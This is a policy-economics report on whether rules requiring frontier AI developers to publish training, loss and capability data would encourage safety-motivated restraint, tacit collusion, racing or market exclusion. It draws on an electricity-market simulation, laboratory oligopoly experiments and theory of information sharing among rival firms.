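# Public Disclosure by Frontier AI Developers: Coordination on Safety, Market Power and Exclusion

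## The question and the terms it needs

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A disclosure rule legally requires such a company to report specified information about its models, training or safety practices to the public, a regulator or both. A few jurisdictions have begun to enact such rules. Arguments for them usually start from how little outsiders know. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that the public and policymakers have only limited knowledge of how developers build, test and safeguard most advanced models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argued that more transparency could advance accountability, public trust and competition.

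Competition is the doubtful item on that list, because rivals also read what a company publishes. Economists have argued since the 1960s over whether better information makes rivals compete harder or helps them compete less.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) showing how well the company's successive models predict text, information that developers normally keep private. Pachocki conceded that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but judged shared safety measures more urgent. Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for the nonprofit evaluator METR, used the chart to calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the measure had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. In December, Anthropic's chief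 science officer replied with that company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). A regulator could use the same numbers to decide which company to inspect, and a rival could use them to decide how hard to push its next model. OpenAI published its chart voluntarily, but a disclosure rule would require both OpenAI and its rivals to publish.

*Market Power and Platform Design in Decentralized Electricity Trading* (Eschenbaum and Greber, 2026) simulates households that trade electricity. In the simulation, showing households past prices cut costs slightly when they competed, but raised costs when they used their influence over the price. AI is a very different market, and it is an open question whether rules that make AI developers publish safety, training and capability data work the same way.

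### What a developer can publish

Bommasani and colleagues use "foundation model" for a model that takes a great deal of data and computing to produce and can power many applications. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models.

A training run is a period of computation in which a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its performance. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

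Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Lawmakers often use it to decide which models a rule covers. It measures what goes into a model, and two developers can get quite different results from the same amount.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before the later training stages, so lower is better. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over the whole text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. For this model it would be 2, which is the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely options.

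A capability evaluation tests what the finished model can do, such as write working code or break into a computer. Models with similar loss can perform differently on these evaluations. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure. Rivals would therefore have different information to react to depending on whether a rule required developers to disclose loss or evaluation results.

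### A seller who earns more by selling less

Suppose one seller has ten units to sell at no further cost, and the price in dollars is 12 minus the number of units sold. Selling all ten brings in $20, at $2 each. Selling only six brings in $36, at $6 each. A seventh unit would sell for $5 but would lower the price of each of the other six by $1.

Market power is this ability to move the price, or the terms on offer, by changing one's own output. Output withholding means supplying less than a price-taking seller would, as the seller does here by leaving four units unsold. (Keeping information secret is different, and this report calls it non-disclosure.) A price-taking seller acts as if its own output had no effect on the price, so it would sell all ten units, because each extra unit still sells for more than it costs. Buyers lose more from withholding than the seller gains, because they would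 have valued the four missing units at $5, $4, $3 and $2, and nobody receives that $14 of value.

Now split the ten units between two sellers, five each.

| How the two sellers behave | Units each sells | Price | Income of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are price-taking | 5 | $2 | $10 |
| Each weighs its own effect on the price | 4 | $4 | $16 |
| Both hold back further, by tacit coordination | 3 | $6 | $18 |

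When both sellers sell four units, each earns $16, and neither can earn more by changing only its own output. Both earn more when each sells three, but a seller who goes up to four while the other stays at three earns $20. They can stay at three because each sees the other's sales and would respond to a fourth unit by selling a fourth itself, which would return both to $16. This is tacit coordination, in which rivals settle on softer competition by watching one another, without an agreement.

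So information about rivals matters most in the bottom row, but the electricity result comes from a different row. Eschenbaum and Greber studied traders who each consider their own effect on the price, and left open whether tacit coordination would make matters worse.

### Four ways a rival can respond

When a developer publishes figures on its latest training run, a rival that reads them may hold back, and outsiders may be safer as a result. Restraint here means that a developer slows, pauses or limits training or release, whatever its motive. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for restraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants capabilities to advance more slowly so that safety work can keep up, with outside evaluators confirming that companies take the time they need. Data from rivals would help because a developer that slows down alone may lose its place, and evidence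 that others have slowed eases that fear. If developers were showing restraint, we would expect later training runs or releases, staff and computing power moving into safety work, and delays that end once the model passes a stated test.

The same delay can also benefit only shareholders. A developer that postpones its next model puts off the cost of training it, and keeps its current model from looking out of date if rivals postpone theirs too. The signs would be higher prices or tighter usage limits than costs can explain, without matching growth in safety work. The delay would also probably end when a newcomer threatens sales, whatever the safety tests show.

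From outside, these two kinds of restraint are hard to tell apart. In both, training slows and releases come later, and a published figure records the pace but not the reason for it. Both can also spread when one firm takes a public step and a rival responds in public. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that after Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators continuing access, OpenAI's chief executive said OpenAI would match the commitment. Two sellers might arrive at three units each in the same way.

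A single decision can also serve both purposes. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would allow more time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Preserving that advantage may make a slowdown feasible, but it also makes critics suspicious. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the industry's request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow. Being ahead is weak evidence of bad faith, though, since a leading company that sincerely feared the technology would make the same request. For outsiders, the motive matters less than whether the delay lowers their risk enough to outweigh higher prices and later benefits.

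The most telling evidence would be how a developer divides its computing power between safety research and capabilities work, but even specialist evaluators may not get to see this. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not let METR assess this division when METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

A published measure can also stall when nobody is holding back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that OpenAI's pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The company's models improved a great deal in that time, almost entirely through post-training, so the flat loss was not a sign of caution.

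A rival that learns it is behind may instead speed up, which this report calls pursuit. Loss figures could help a pursuer because, as Kaplan notes, researchers can use them to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pursuit would appear as larger chip orders, bigger training runs, earlier releases and shorter safety testing. These changes would count as a response only if they came after the disclosure and went beyond what the rival had already planned, which outsiders seldom know.

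Exclusion is conduct or rules that keep rivals or entrants out of a market or raise their costs. Established developers could turn the published measures into standards that only they can meet, or into a common limit that preserves the current ranking of developers. The duty to report may itself exclude, since a compliance cost that is minor for a large company can be serious for a small one. Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had drawn accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to benefit itself. Signs of exclusion would include fewer new firms, developers that keep their training runs just under a legal threshold, and a growing market share for the leading companies. But Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps most firms out with or without a rule.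 A shortage of entrants is therefore weak evidence of exclusion unless one can compare the field before and after the rule, or above and below its threshold.

### What must hold for the electricity result to carry over

Much of this lies outside what Eschenbaum and Greber modelled. No traders enter or leave their market, and none compete for a lead. Withholding in their market also has no safety benefit to offset its cost, whereas delaying an AI model may spare outsiders harm that prices don't reflect. Their finding that information makes market power more costly could still apply to frontier AI, but only if three things are true.

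Market power would do much damage only if there were few firms. Eschenbaum and Greber measured this damage as a strategic premium, which is the extra system cost when traders use their market power, as a percentage of the cost under price-taking. When they divided a fixed amount of battery storage equally among its owners, the premium was 37% with one owner, 17% with two and 0.9% with three. But in the study's main simulation, of a somewhat different community in which three owners had batteries of unequal size, the premium was still about 6%. Bommasani and colleagues named frontier models from eight companies in early 2025, which would be enough to almost remove the worry if the results for equal owners applied directly to AI. However, eight developers of very unequal strength, whose models are imperfect substitutes for one another, might compete less than their number suggests.

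Output would also have to affect the price. Under one of the pricing rules that Eschenbaum and Greber tried, sellers receive a fixed price whenever demand exceeds supply. The premium disappeared under that rule because sellers gained nothing by holding back. With AI, it is less clear what counts as output. It could be the computing power a developer devotes to serving customers, in which case rationing it might raise the price they pay. It could also be new models, in which case holding one back would have to keep up the price of those already on sale. In either case, a developer that holds back mostly loses business if customers can easily switch to a rival or to a model they can download and run themselves.

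Finally, rivals would have to learn something they did not already know. AI developers start with far more information than the traders in the simulation who could not see past prices and saw only their own situation. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that the sudden improvement in OpenAI's curve fitted the common knowledge that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then brought two years of research into use at once. If so, competitors gained less from the chart than Pachocki feared. They would also struggle to compare it with their own results, because OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase, as Cotra and colleagues explain. Mowshowitz notes that scores also shift with the training data and with the way a model cuts text into pieces. A rival could probably learn from such a chart how fast OpenAI was improving, but much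 less about how far ahead it was.

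## Controlled tests in simulated and laboratory markets

The electricity result should be checked in its own market before it is extended to AI. Eschenbaum and Greber ran several other tests on the simulated community they used to test disclosure, and those tests help considerably in interpreting the disclosure result. Their simulation leaves out people's tendency to copy successful rivals. Laboratory experiments with human players allow for this copying, and some of them suggest the opposite result.

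### How the simulated market works

The community has six members, three of which own batteries. Two of these are households with solar panels, and the third only stores power. The other three members make no decisions. In each hour of a simulated day, the battery owners choose how much to charge or discharge, and a platform sets the prices at which members trade. The platform buys any shortfall from the outside grid at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) and sells any surplus to it at 5 cents.

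The price a seller receives depends on *r*, the community's total supply divided by its total demand. If supply exceeds demand, the seller gets 5 cents. Otherwise the price in dollars is

*p* = 0.015 / (0.25*r* + 0.05),

which falls from 30 cents when there is almost no supply to 5 cents when supply just meets demand.

This formula gives a battery owner a reason to withhold power. Suppose members want 10 kWh one evening and only one owner has power to sell. Selling 3 kWh at 12 cents each brings in 36 cents. Selling 4 kWh at 10 cents each brings in 40 cents, so the fourth adds only 4 cents. Power left in the battery at the end of the day is valued at 5 cents per kWh, so an owner who considers how their sales affect the price stops at three. A price-taking owner compares the 10-cent price with the 5 cents and keeps selling. When the owner stops at three, the platform has to buy the fourth kWh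 from the grid for 30 cents, so withholding costs the community much more than it earns the owner. In one set of runs, the three battery owners together gained about 6 cents a day by using their market power, while the community's grid bill rose by 49 cents.

In the simulation, a small neural network controls each owner's battery, charging or discharging it based on what the owner can observe. Eschenbaum and Greber trained the networks on 1,000 simulated days and tested them on 100 others. Because they knew the pricing formula, they could calculate exactly how changing a network's behaviour would alter its owner's bill, and adjust the network to lower that bill. They trained the networks once with the owner's effect on the price included in this calculation, which produced strategic traders, and once with the price held fixed, which produced price-taking ones, keeping everything else the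 same. They repeated the exercise with five random seeds, which set the starting points for the simulation's random numbers.

Eschenbaum and Greber judged each outcome by the community's net daily bill from the grid, since payments between members cancel out. They also froze all the networks but one and retrained that one, to see whether its owner could do better. In the baseline community, no owner could save even a cent a day, so the strategic traders were close to their best responses to one another.

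### What disclosure did to costs

Eschenbaum and Greber then gave the traders more information about the market. The table shows the average daily cost with and without the extra information, with standard deviations across the five seeds in brackets. The last column shows how much less the strategic traders sold than the price-taking ones.

| Information | Price-taking cost | Strategic cost | Strategic premium | Output withheld |
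|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | $5.69 (0.66) | $6.22 (0.55) | 9.3% | 5.1% |
| With market information | $5.64 (0.57) | $6.75 (0.94) | 19.7% | 3.8% |

Eschenbaum and Greber's main text describes the extra information as past prices, but according to the appendix, the prices were running estimates for the current hour. Even the traders with private information saw the midpoint between the platform's buying and selling prices, along with their own battery level, demand and solar output and the time of day. Disclosure gave them the two prices separately, the gap between those prices, and the average total demand and supply. The study therefore compared traders who had a rough price signal with traders who had a fairly detailed picture of the whole market.

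None of the simulated traders saw what any particular rival did. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a regulator that published industry totals, such as the computing power in use across all developers. A rule that made each developer publish its own figures would give rivals information about one another that the simulated traders never had.

The cost figures are also noisy. Disclosure saved the price-taking traders 5 cents a day, but if the runs were independent, the standard error of that difference (the typical size of the error that chance introduces) would be about 39 cents. These traders' cost with disclosure, $5.64, was also lower than the $5.67 that Eschenbaum and Greber report for a central planner who sees everything and controls every battery. Separate traders should not be able to beat such a planner, so a gap of a few cents between runs means very little.

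The rise in strategic cost is larger, at 53 cents, but chance could easily produce it if the runs were independent, since the standard error would then be about 49 cents. The runs may not be independent, because Eschenbaum and Greber list the same five seeds for all their tests, and two runs with the same seed may share the same weather and demand. In another test on this community, the gap between strategic and price-taking cost had a standard deviation of only 18 cents, far less than the costs themselves usually had. If the strategic runs with and without disclosure were perfectly correlated, the standard error would be about 17 cents, a third of the rise. Averages and standard deviations don't show how closely the runs moved together, so settling this would require the cost for each seed. Eschenbaum and Greber advise caution about the magnitudes because the strategic results varied so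 much between seeds.

One comparison does suggest that disclosure has a real effect. Eschenbaum and Greber trained the same community three times with private information, and strategic trading cost 36, 49 and 53 cents a day more than price-taking. With disclosure, it cost $1.11 a day more, well above that range.

It is harder to explain why the traders did not withhold more. The last column of the table fell slightly, whereas we might expect it to rise if better information had simply helped them use their market power. But the total withheld is a poor guide to cost. When Eschenbaum and Greber tried a pricing rule under which the price fell in a straight line as supply grew, strategic traders withheld 3.3% of output and added only 4 cents to the daily bill. Under the ratio formula, they withheld 4.0% and added 49 cents. Traders who see the market more clearly might withhold a similar amount,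 but at hours when it does more harm.

Alternatively, the networks may have learned badly. With disclosure, each network had nine inputs instead of five, but Eschenbaum and Greber gave it no extra training. Poor learning in one or two of the five seeds would raise both the average cost and the spread, as happened here. Retraining one trader at a time would help distinguish the two explanations, but the published results of that check are for the baseline community, which had no disclosure.

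The result is suggestive evidence that disclosure does harm and almost no evidence that it helps. Even taken at face value, the harm is modest compared with the platform's benefit. A household with neither panels nor a battery saved $664 a year by trading on the platform with price-taking owners, and market power reduced that saving by $51. If disclosure doubled that reduction, the household would still keep most of its saving.

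### Where market power faded

Eschenbaum and Greber have firmer results on what reduces market power. The strategic premium fell from 37% with one owner to under 1% with three equal owners, and withholding fell with it. A single owner withheld 71% of what a price-taking owner would have sold, two owners withheld 34%, and three withheld almost nothing. The drop in the premium is much too large to be noise, since a single owner added 75 cents to a daily bill with a standard deviation of around 20 cents.

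Competition may not explain all of the narrowing in the gap between strategic and price-taking costs. Strategic cost fell from $2.77 with one battery owner to $2.30 with three, but price-taking cost, the benchmark, rose from $2.02 to $2.28, although the community's total storage stayed the same. That rise accounts for about a third of the narrowing. Perhaps several price-taking networks manage divided storage less well than one network manages all of it. Eschenbaum and Greber also doubled and tripled the six-member community, giving it six and then nine battery owners, and the premium fell from 9.3% to nearly zero. They ran each of these larger communities with only one seed.

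Eschenbaum and Greber tested disclosure in only one setting, with three unequal battery owners and the ratio formula. They did not test it with more owners or with the pricing rules that had nearly removed the premium. A reasonable guess is that disclosure does little harm where there is little market power for it to increase. In the simulation, going from three equal owners to one raised the premium by 36 percentage points, while disclosure raised it by about ten. This suggests that, if AI is at all similar, the number of comparable developers matters more than what they publish.

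### People who can see each rival

The simulated traders learned only from their own bills, but people in a market also learn from one another, which can reverse the effect of information.

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000), in *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition*, recruited 96 people at Humboldt University in Berlin and put them in groups of four. Each player ran a firm for 40 rounds against the same three rivals and earned cash in proportion to the firm's profit. Players chose how much to produce in half of the groups and what price to charge in the other half. The four products were similar but not identical. A firm's price started at 300 and fell by 1 for each unit the firm sold and by two-thirds for each unit a rival sold. Every unit cost 2 to make.

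All the players knew how the market worked and had an on-screen calculator that found the most profitable response to whatever they expected their rivals to do. After each round, players in half of the groups learned only their rivals' average output or price. Players in the other half also learned each rival's choice and profit.

The table compares the output-setting groups, averaged over the last 20 rounds, with three theoretical outcomes.

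| Outcome | Output per firm | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Theory: firms maximise their joint profit | 49.7 | 151.0 |
| Theory: each firm responds best to the others | 74.5 | 76.5 |
| Players who saw only averages | 74.66 | 76.30 |
| Players who also saw each rival | 83.42 | 52.17 |
| Theory: firms copy the most profitable rival | 89.4 | 31.8 |

Players who saw only averages behaved almost exactly as best-response theory predicts. Players who saw information about each rival produced more, and the price fell by almost a third. Each of the six groups with full information produced more on average than any of the six without it. Tacit coordination would be expected to have the opposite effect.

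Huck and colleagues explain this result by imitation, an idea from a 1997 model by the economist Vega-Redondo. Suppose all four firms produce 74.5 units, the level at which none can gain by changing its output alone, and each earns 5,550. One firm then raises its output to 84.5. Its profit falls to 5,450, but the lower prices cut each rival's profit to about 5,054, so it now earns the most of the four. If the other three copy it, each firm earns about 3,760. The process can repeat as long as a firm that produces more than its rivals also earns more than they do. A player who sees only the average output cannot tell which firm earned the most, and so cannot copy it.

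Individual players' choices fit this account. In the output-setting groups with full information, 50.3% of choices came within a tenth of the most profitable output of the previous round, while 32.2% came that close to the best response. In the groups without that information, 59.1% of choices came that close to the best response.

In groups that set prices, the average price was 45.23 when players saw averages and 41.33 when they saw data on each rival, a difference that could be due to chance. Huck and colleagues suggest that copying the most profitable price-setter usually means charging less, which players can immediately see lowers the profit on each unit, whereas the harm from producing more is less obvious. How firms compete therefore affects how they use the same information, and frontier developers compete on price, capacity and how soon they release new models.

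Huck and colleagues note that imitation is not the only possible explanation. Players who want to earn more than their rivals, even at the expense of their own profits, would also end up producing 89.4 units each. This explanation may be more useful for AI. A developer that wants to be ahead could respond to a rival's published results by speeding up its own work, even if the race left all the developers poorer. It would then be trying to beat its rival rather than tacitly coordinating with it.

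The pattern also appeared with identical products, in an output-setting experiment that Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1998) reported in a working paper with the same title. Groups that saw only totals produced 82.56 units, and groups that saw figures for each rival produced 91.60. Total output would have been 79.2 units if each firm had responded optimally to the others, and the price would have fallen to the cost of production at 99 units.

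None of the groups in the 2000 study came close to the joint maximum. Huck and colleagues reviewed other experiments and found that in output-setting games, players often restrict output together when there are two of them, rarely when there are three, and almost never when there are four. This is somewhat reassuring for a field with several frontier developers. But the players were strangers who met for 90 minutes and could not talk, whereas developers watch one another for years and their chief executives reply to one another in public.

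### Earnings and choices work differently

The players with full information saw both their rivals' choices and their rivals' earnings, and the two kinds of information might have different effects. Fiala and Suetens (2017), in *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games*, tried to separate these effects by pooling 50 treatments from 18 studies of markets with more than two firms. They scored each treatment on a scale where 0 means that each firm chose its best response to the others and 1 means that the firms maximised their joint profit.

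Players competed harder when they saw each firm's earnings, and so which firms were doing best. This lowered the score by about 0.64, after allowing for the number of firms and the type of competition. Players held back more when they saw only what others had chosen. The score rose by about 0.49 when they saw each firm's choices and by about 0.41 when they saw total or average choices.

The evidence on earnings is the stronger of the two. Fiala and Suetens worried that journals might prefer experiments with striking results, so they repeated the analysis without the studies that varied what players could see. The effect of information about earnings remained, but the effect of information about total or average choices did not, and in one version it changed sign. They also found no significant effect of earnings information in the first round, before players had seen any earnings. This is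 consistent with imitation, since players had no one to copy yet, but also with players becoming more competitive once they see how unequal the results are.

Fiala and Suetens ran the same analysis on 71 studies of public-goods games, in which each player decides how much money to keep and how much to pay into a pot that benefits the whole group. Everyone does best if all pay in, but each player is tempted to keep the money. Showing players' individual earnings cut contributions by about 12 percentage points, and showing their individual choices raised contributions by about 6.

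This creates a problem for a disclosure rule. A developer that slows down for safety is in much the same position as a player who pays into the pot, since it bears the loss and everyone shares the benefit, while one that slows down to keep prices high is like a firm in the market experiments. If publishing individual earnings discourages both kinds of slowdown and publishing individual choices encourages both, lawmakers cannot encourage slowdowns for safety without also encouraging those that keep prices high just by selecting which figures developers publish.

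The same results suggest that the effect of disclosure depends on which figures are published. A capability score resembles the earnings in these experiments, because it shows who is ahead and whom to copy. The length of a safety-testing period, or the computing power used in a training run, is more like a player's choice. If so, publishing capability scores would tend to speed rivals up, while publishing figures on testing would make it easier for them to slow down together. These experiments cannot confirm the comparison, because their players had only money at stake.

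Fiala and Suetens also left out experiments in which players could talk to each other, and talking may change the result. They point to an experiment by Gomez-Martinez and colleagues in which players could agree openly on how much to produce, and information about rivals' profits led to more collusion rather than less.

### What players reveal when they have a choice

In all these tests, the experimenters decided what players could see. Without a disclosure rule, a firm decides for itself what to reveal, and it has reason to be selective.

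Jansen and Pollak (2015), in *Strategic Disclosure of Demand Information by Duopolists*, studied such decisions with 210 students at the University of Cologne. The students played 50 rounds in pairs, changing partners every round, which made it hard to collude. Demand was either low or high, usually with equal chances, and each player had a known probability of finding out which. A player who found out could tell the rival or keep quiet, but could not lie. The rival could not tell whether a silent player was withholding information or had none. Both players then chose an output or a price.

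The table shows how often informed players disclosed what they knew. In some treatments only one of the two players could find out about demand, and in the others each had a 90% chance of doing so.

| Players chose | Products | Who could find out | Disclosed low demand | Disclosed high demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Identical | One player | 97.8% | 46.4% |
| Output | Identical | Both | 85.5% | 56.1% |
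| Output | Similar | One player | 81.8% | 13.6% |
| Price | Similar | One player | 38.9% | 94.7% |
| Price | Similar | Both | 41.9% | 84.5% |

Players tended to share facts that would make their rival compete less aggressively. Those who chose output mostly passed on bad news, which discourages a rival from producing much, while those who chose prices mostly passed on good news, which encourages a rival to charge more.

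Players gained only a limited advantage by keeping quiet about demand, because the player who could not find out about it treated silence almost like an announcement that demand was high. In the first treatment in the table, that player produced an average of 85.2 units after hearing that demand was low, 108.5 after hearing that it was high, and 105.3 after hearing nothing. This response to silence was sensible because, given players' disclosure rates, demand was high in about five out of six silent rounds.

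A rule that made players publish everything they knew would therefore reveal the facts they preferred to hide, which are the ones that make a rival compete harder. It could increase competition even in a market with only two firms. The gain might be small where rivals can already infer what a firm is hiding from its silence, and many players would disclose everything without the rule. Jansen and Pollak asked students to commit to a disclosure policy in advance. In the output-setting treatments where low and high demand were equally likely, 42 of the 90 students chose to disclose only low demand, but 39 chose to disclose everything.

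The players missed one consequence of disclosure. A firm that announces high demand tells its rival that the market is large, but also that the firm will produce a lot, which might persuade the rival to produce less. Jansen and Pollak designed a treatment in which this second message should have mattered more for one player. Demand was low 90% of the time, and that player had only a 30% chance of learning it. In theory the player should have disclosed only high demand, but students in that role disclosed high demand 36.6% of the time and low demand 93.5% of the time, much like everyone else.

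An AI developer that publishes the size of its next training run likewise tells rivals both how much it expects from larger runs and how aggressively it intends to compete. Its strategists have more time to consider this than students in a two-hour session, and may choose more deliberately which plans to make public.

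## Theory of what firms do with information about rivals

Economic theory distinguishes two uses of information, and a disclosure rule would provide information for both. Knowing how strong demand is helps a firm choose its current output or price. Knowing what rivals have been doing helps firms maintain a tacit understanding, because they can see who breaks it. Rivals would learn mostly about demand from a developer's sales figures, and mostly about its conduct from its training compute.

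### Learning about demand

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and each decides how much to make. The price is *a* − *Q*, where *Q* is their total output and *a* measures the strength of demand. Demand is uncertain, and *a* is equally likely to be 9 or 15.

If neither firm knows *a*, each plans for the average of 12 and makes four units. The price is then $1 or $7, so each firm earns $4 or $28, an average of $16. If both firms know *a*, each makes *a*/3 units, which is three or five. The price is then $3 or $5, and each firm earns $9 or $25, an average of $17. Buyers also gain. Their surplus, which is what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay, equals *Q*²/2 and averages $32 when neither firm knows *a* and $34 when both do.

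In general, informed firms each earn *a*²/9, and the average of *a*² exceeds the square of the average of *a* by the variance, Var(*a*). Revealing *a* therefore raises each firm's expected profit by Var(*a*)/9 and buyers' expected surplus by 2Var(*a*)/9. In the example the variance is 9, which gives the gains of $1 and $2. Average output stays at eight units, so the whole gain comes from producing less when demand is weak and more when it is strong.

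The result for buyers reverses if firms set prices instead. Suppose the two products are similar but not identical, and each firm's unit sales equal *a* minus its own price plus half its rival's price, where *a* is equally likely to be 9 or 15. Firms that don't know *a* both charge $8, sell five units each when it is 9 and eleven when it is 15, and earn $64 each on average. Firms that know *a* charge $6 and sell six units each when it is 9, charge $10 and sell ten when it is 15, and earn $68 on average. Buyers' surplus, which in this model is proportional to the square of the units sold, is about 7% lower on average when firms know *a*, because they charge most when buyers most want the product.

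*Optimal Disclosure of Private Information to Competitors* (Rodríguez Olivera, 2022) studies a price-setting market in which only one of two firms knows demand, as when Amazon knows more than the merchants who sell alongside it. The informed firm does best by telling its rival everything, even if it learns nothing in return, because a rival that knows demand is strong will charge more. A regulator acting for buyers would restrict this sharing, but not always completely. If the products are close substitutes, buyers do best when the regulator privately gives the uninformed firm some of the information. The informed firm then can't tell what its rival believes, so the two sometimes set different prices and buyers can choose the cheaper product.

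Public information has the opposite effect, because each firm can also use it to predict what the others are likely to charge. Myatt and Wallace (2018), in *Information Use and Acquisition in Price-Setting Oligopolies*, found that price-setting firms respond more strongly to a public signal than to an equally accurate private one. Buyers would prefer firms to respond less. Small firms rely most on public signals, because they have little effect on the general price level and need to predict it. If AI developers behave similarly, published figures on demand would influence small developers' prices more than those of the leaders.

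Frontier developers choose both capacity and prices, so a published demand forecast could both help buyers, by guiding how many chips developers order, and hurt them, by guiding what developers charge.

### Why the amount of information is a poor guide

Information did not change average output in the quantity example. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2021) proved more generally, in *Information, market power, and price volatility*, that when traders choose quantities, market power equals 1/*N* whatever the traders know, where *N* is the number of traders. They measured market power as the gap between what one more unit is worth to a trader and its price, divided by the price.

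The outcome is no longer certain when traders submit schedules stating how much they would trade at every possible price, as bidders do in some electricity and bond auctions. Even when the traders know almost everything, market power can range from none to so much that trade stops, depending on very small differences in what they know.

The reason is that prices now carry information. Suppose the value of a good to each buyer has a shared part and a personal part, and buyers are slightly unsure of the shared part. A high price suggests that other buyers have had good news about it, so each buyer cuts back less as the price rises. Anyone who wants an extra unit must then push the price up further to get it, and so has a stronger reason to buy less. If buyers are instead sure of the shared part and slightly unsure of the personal parts, a high price is not evidence that the good is worth more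 to them, and market power is lower.

Bergemann and colleagues needed rather artificial patterns of information to produce the extreme cases. With more natural patterns, market power never exceeded that of a single buyer facing the whole supply. AI developers mostly post prices and reserve capacity, so the result applies to them loosely at best. It also doesn't explain the electricity simulation, in which traders chose quantities. But it is a good reason to distrust any argument that more information increases or reduces competition if that argument leaves out how firms compete.

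### Catching a rival who cheats

These firms all interact only once. Firms that interact repeatedly can also reward and punish one another, but to do so they need to know what their rivals did.

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, assumed that rivals would like to act together as a monopolist and argued that the difficulty of policing one another stops them. A firm that secretly cuts its price earns more than one that keeps to the agreement, but only until rivals notice and match the cut. If rivals are slow to notice, the group can keep prices only slightly above the competitive level, because higher prices would make cheating too profitable.

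Suppose a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about any one secret discount. If a seller gives the discount to 100 customers, the chance that the rival finds out is 63%, and with 1,000 customers it is almost certain. Stigler therefore expected secret discounts to go to a few large buyers. Without direct evidence, a firm has to infer secret price-cutting from the customers it loses, but customers also leave for innocent reasons. Stigler considered sealed bidding, with bids opened publicly by officials and each bidder's price identified, "the ideal instrument for the detection of price-cutting". A rule requiring publication of the prices in each AI developer's large contracts would also let rivals detect price cuts.

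Overgaard and Møllgaard (2005), in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, express the detection problem as an inequality. Let *T*, the temptation, be the extra profit a firm earns each month while it cheats unnoticed. Let *D*, the deterrent, be the profit it loses each month after its rivals notice and go back to competing for good. Let δ be the value today of a dollar that arrives next month. If rivals notice after *L* months, the cheat gains *T* for *L* months and loses *D* in every month after that. In today's money, the gains are worth *T*(1 − δ^*L*)/(1 − δ) and the losses *D*δ^*L*/(1 − δ). Cheating doesn't pay if the losses are at least as large, which simplifies to

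δ^*L* ≥ *T* / (*T* + *D*).

If *a* is known to be 12, the two quantity-setting firms match the pair of sellers introduced earlier, who earn $18 each at the monopoly output of three units each and $16 each if they compete. If they can make fractions of a unit, the best way to cheat is to make 4.5 units, which earns $20.25. So *T* is $2.25, *D* is $2, and the right-hand side is 9/17, or about 0.53, for any value of *a*. If δ is 0.9, then δ^6 is 0.531 and δ^7 is 0.478, so the firms can sustain the monopoly output if cheating is detected within six months, but not if detection takes seven.

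Slower data would weaken the firms' coordination without ending it. As Stigler's argument suggests, they could still coordinate by holding back less output, which makes cheating less tempting. In this example, each firm can hold back up to 16δ^*L*/(9 − δ^*L*) units from the competitive output of four, and never has reason to hold back more than one.

| Months before rivals notice | Units each firm holds back | Price |
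|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | 1.00 | $6.00 |
| 12 | 0.52 | $5.04 |
| 24 | 0.14 | $4.29 |
| Never notice | 0 | $4.00 |

Moving from annual to half-yearly data would benefit these firms and harm their buyers substantially. A further move to monthly data would change nothing, because the price would already be at the monopoly level.

A δ of 0.9 a month implies much more impatience than ordinary interest rates do. With a δ of 0.99, the firms could sustain the monopoly output even if cheating took 63 months to detect, and the speed of the data would hardly matter. But δ should also reflect the chance that the arrangement ends for some other reason. If there is a 10% chance each month that a new entrant or a technical breakthrough ends it, δ cannot be above 0.9. Fast data therefore helps tacit coordination most in unstable markets, and frontier AI is among the most unstable.

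The limit tightens as the number of firms grows, from six months with two identical firms to three months with eight. But the data can be quite unreliable and still deter cheating. Overgaard and Møllgaard also consider rivals who either notice cheating at once or miss it, and with the figures above, a one-in-eight chance of noticing it each month is enough.

When the inequality holds, firms could hold back together, but they might equally well compete, as groups of four nearly always did in the experiments reviewed earlier. To coordinate, firms have to reach a common understanding of how much each will hold back. Overgaard and Møllgaard argue that talking about future plans helps firms reach that understanding, while data on past conduct helps them police it. Drawing on work by the economist Kai-Uwe Kühn, they would ban private exchanges of future price and production plans, treat firm-level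 data on past prices and quantities with great suspicion, and usually allow industry totals. They are more lenient about plans that firms announce in public, especially when an announcement commits the firm to its customers.

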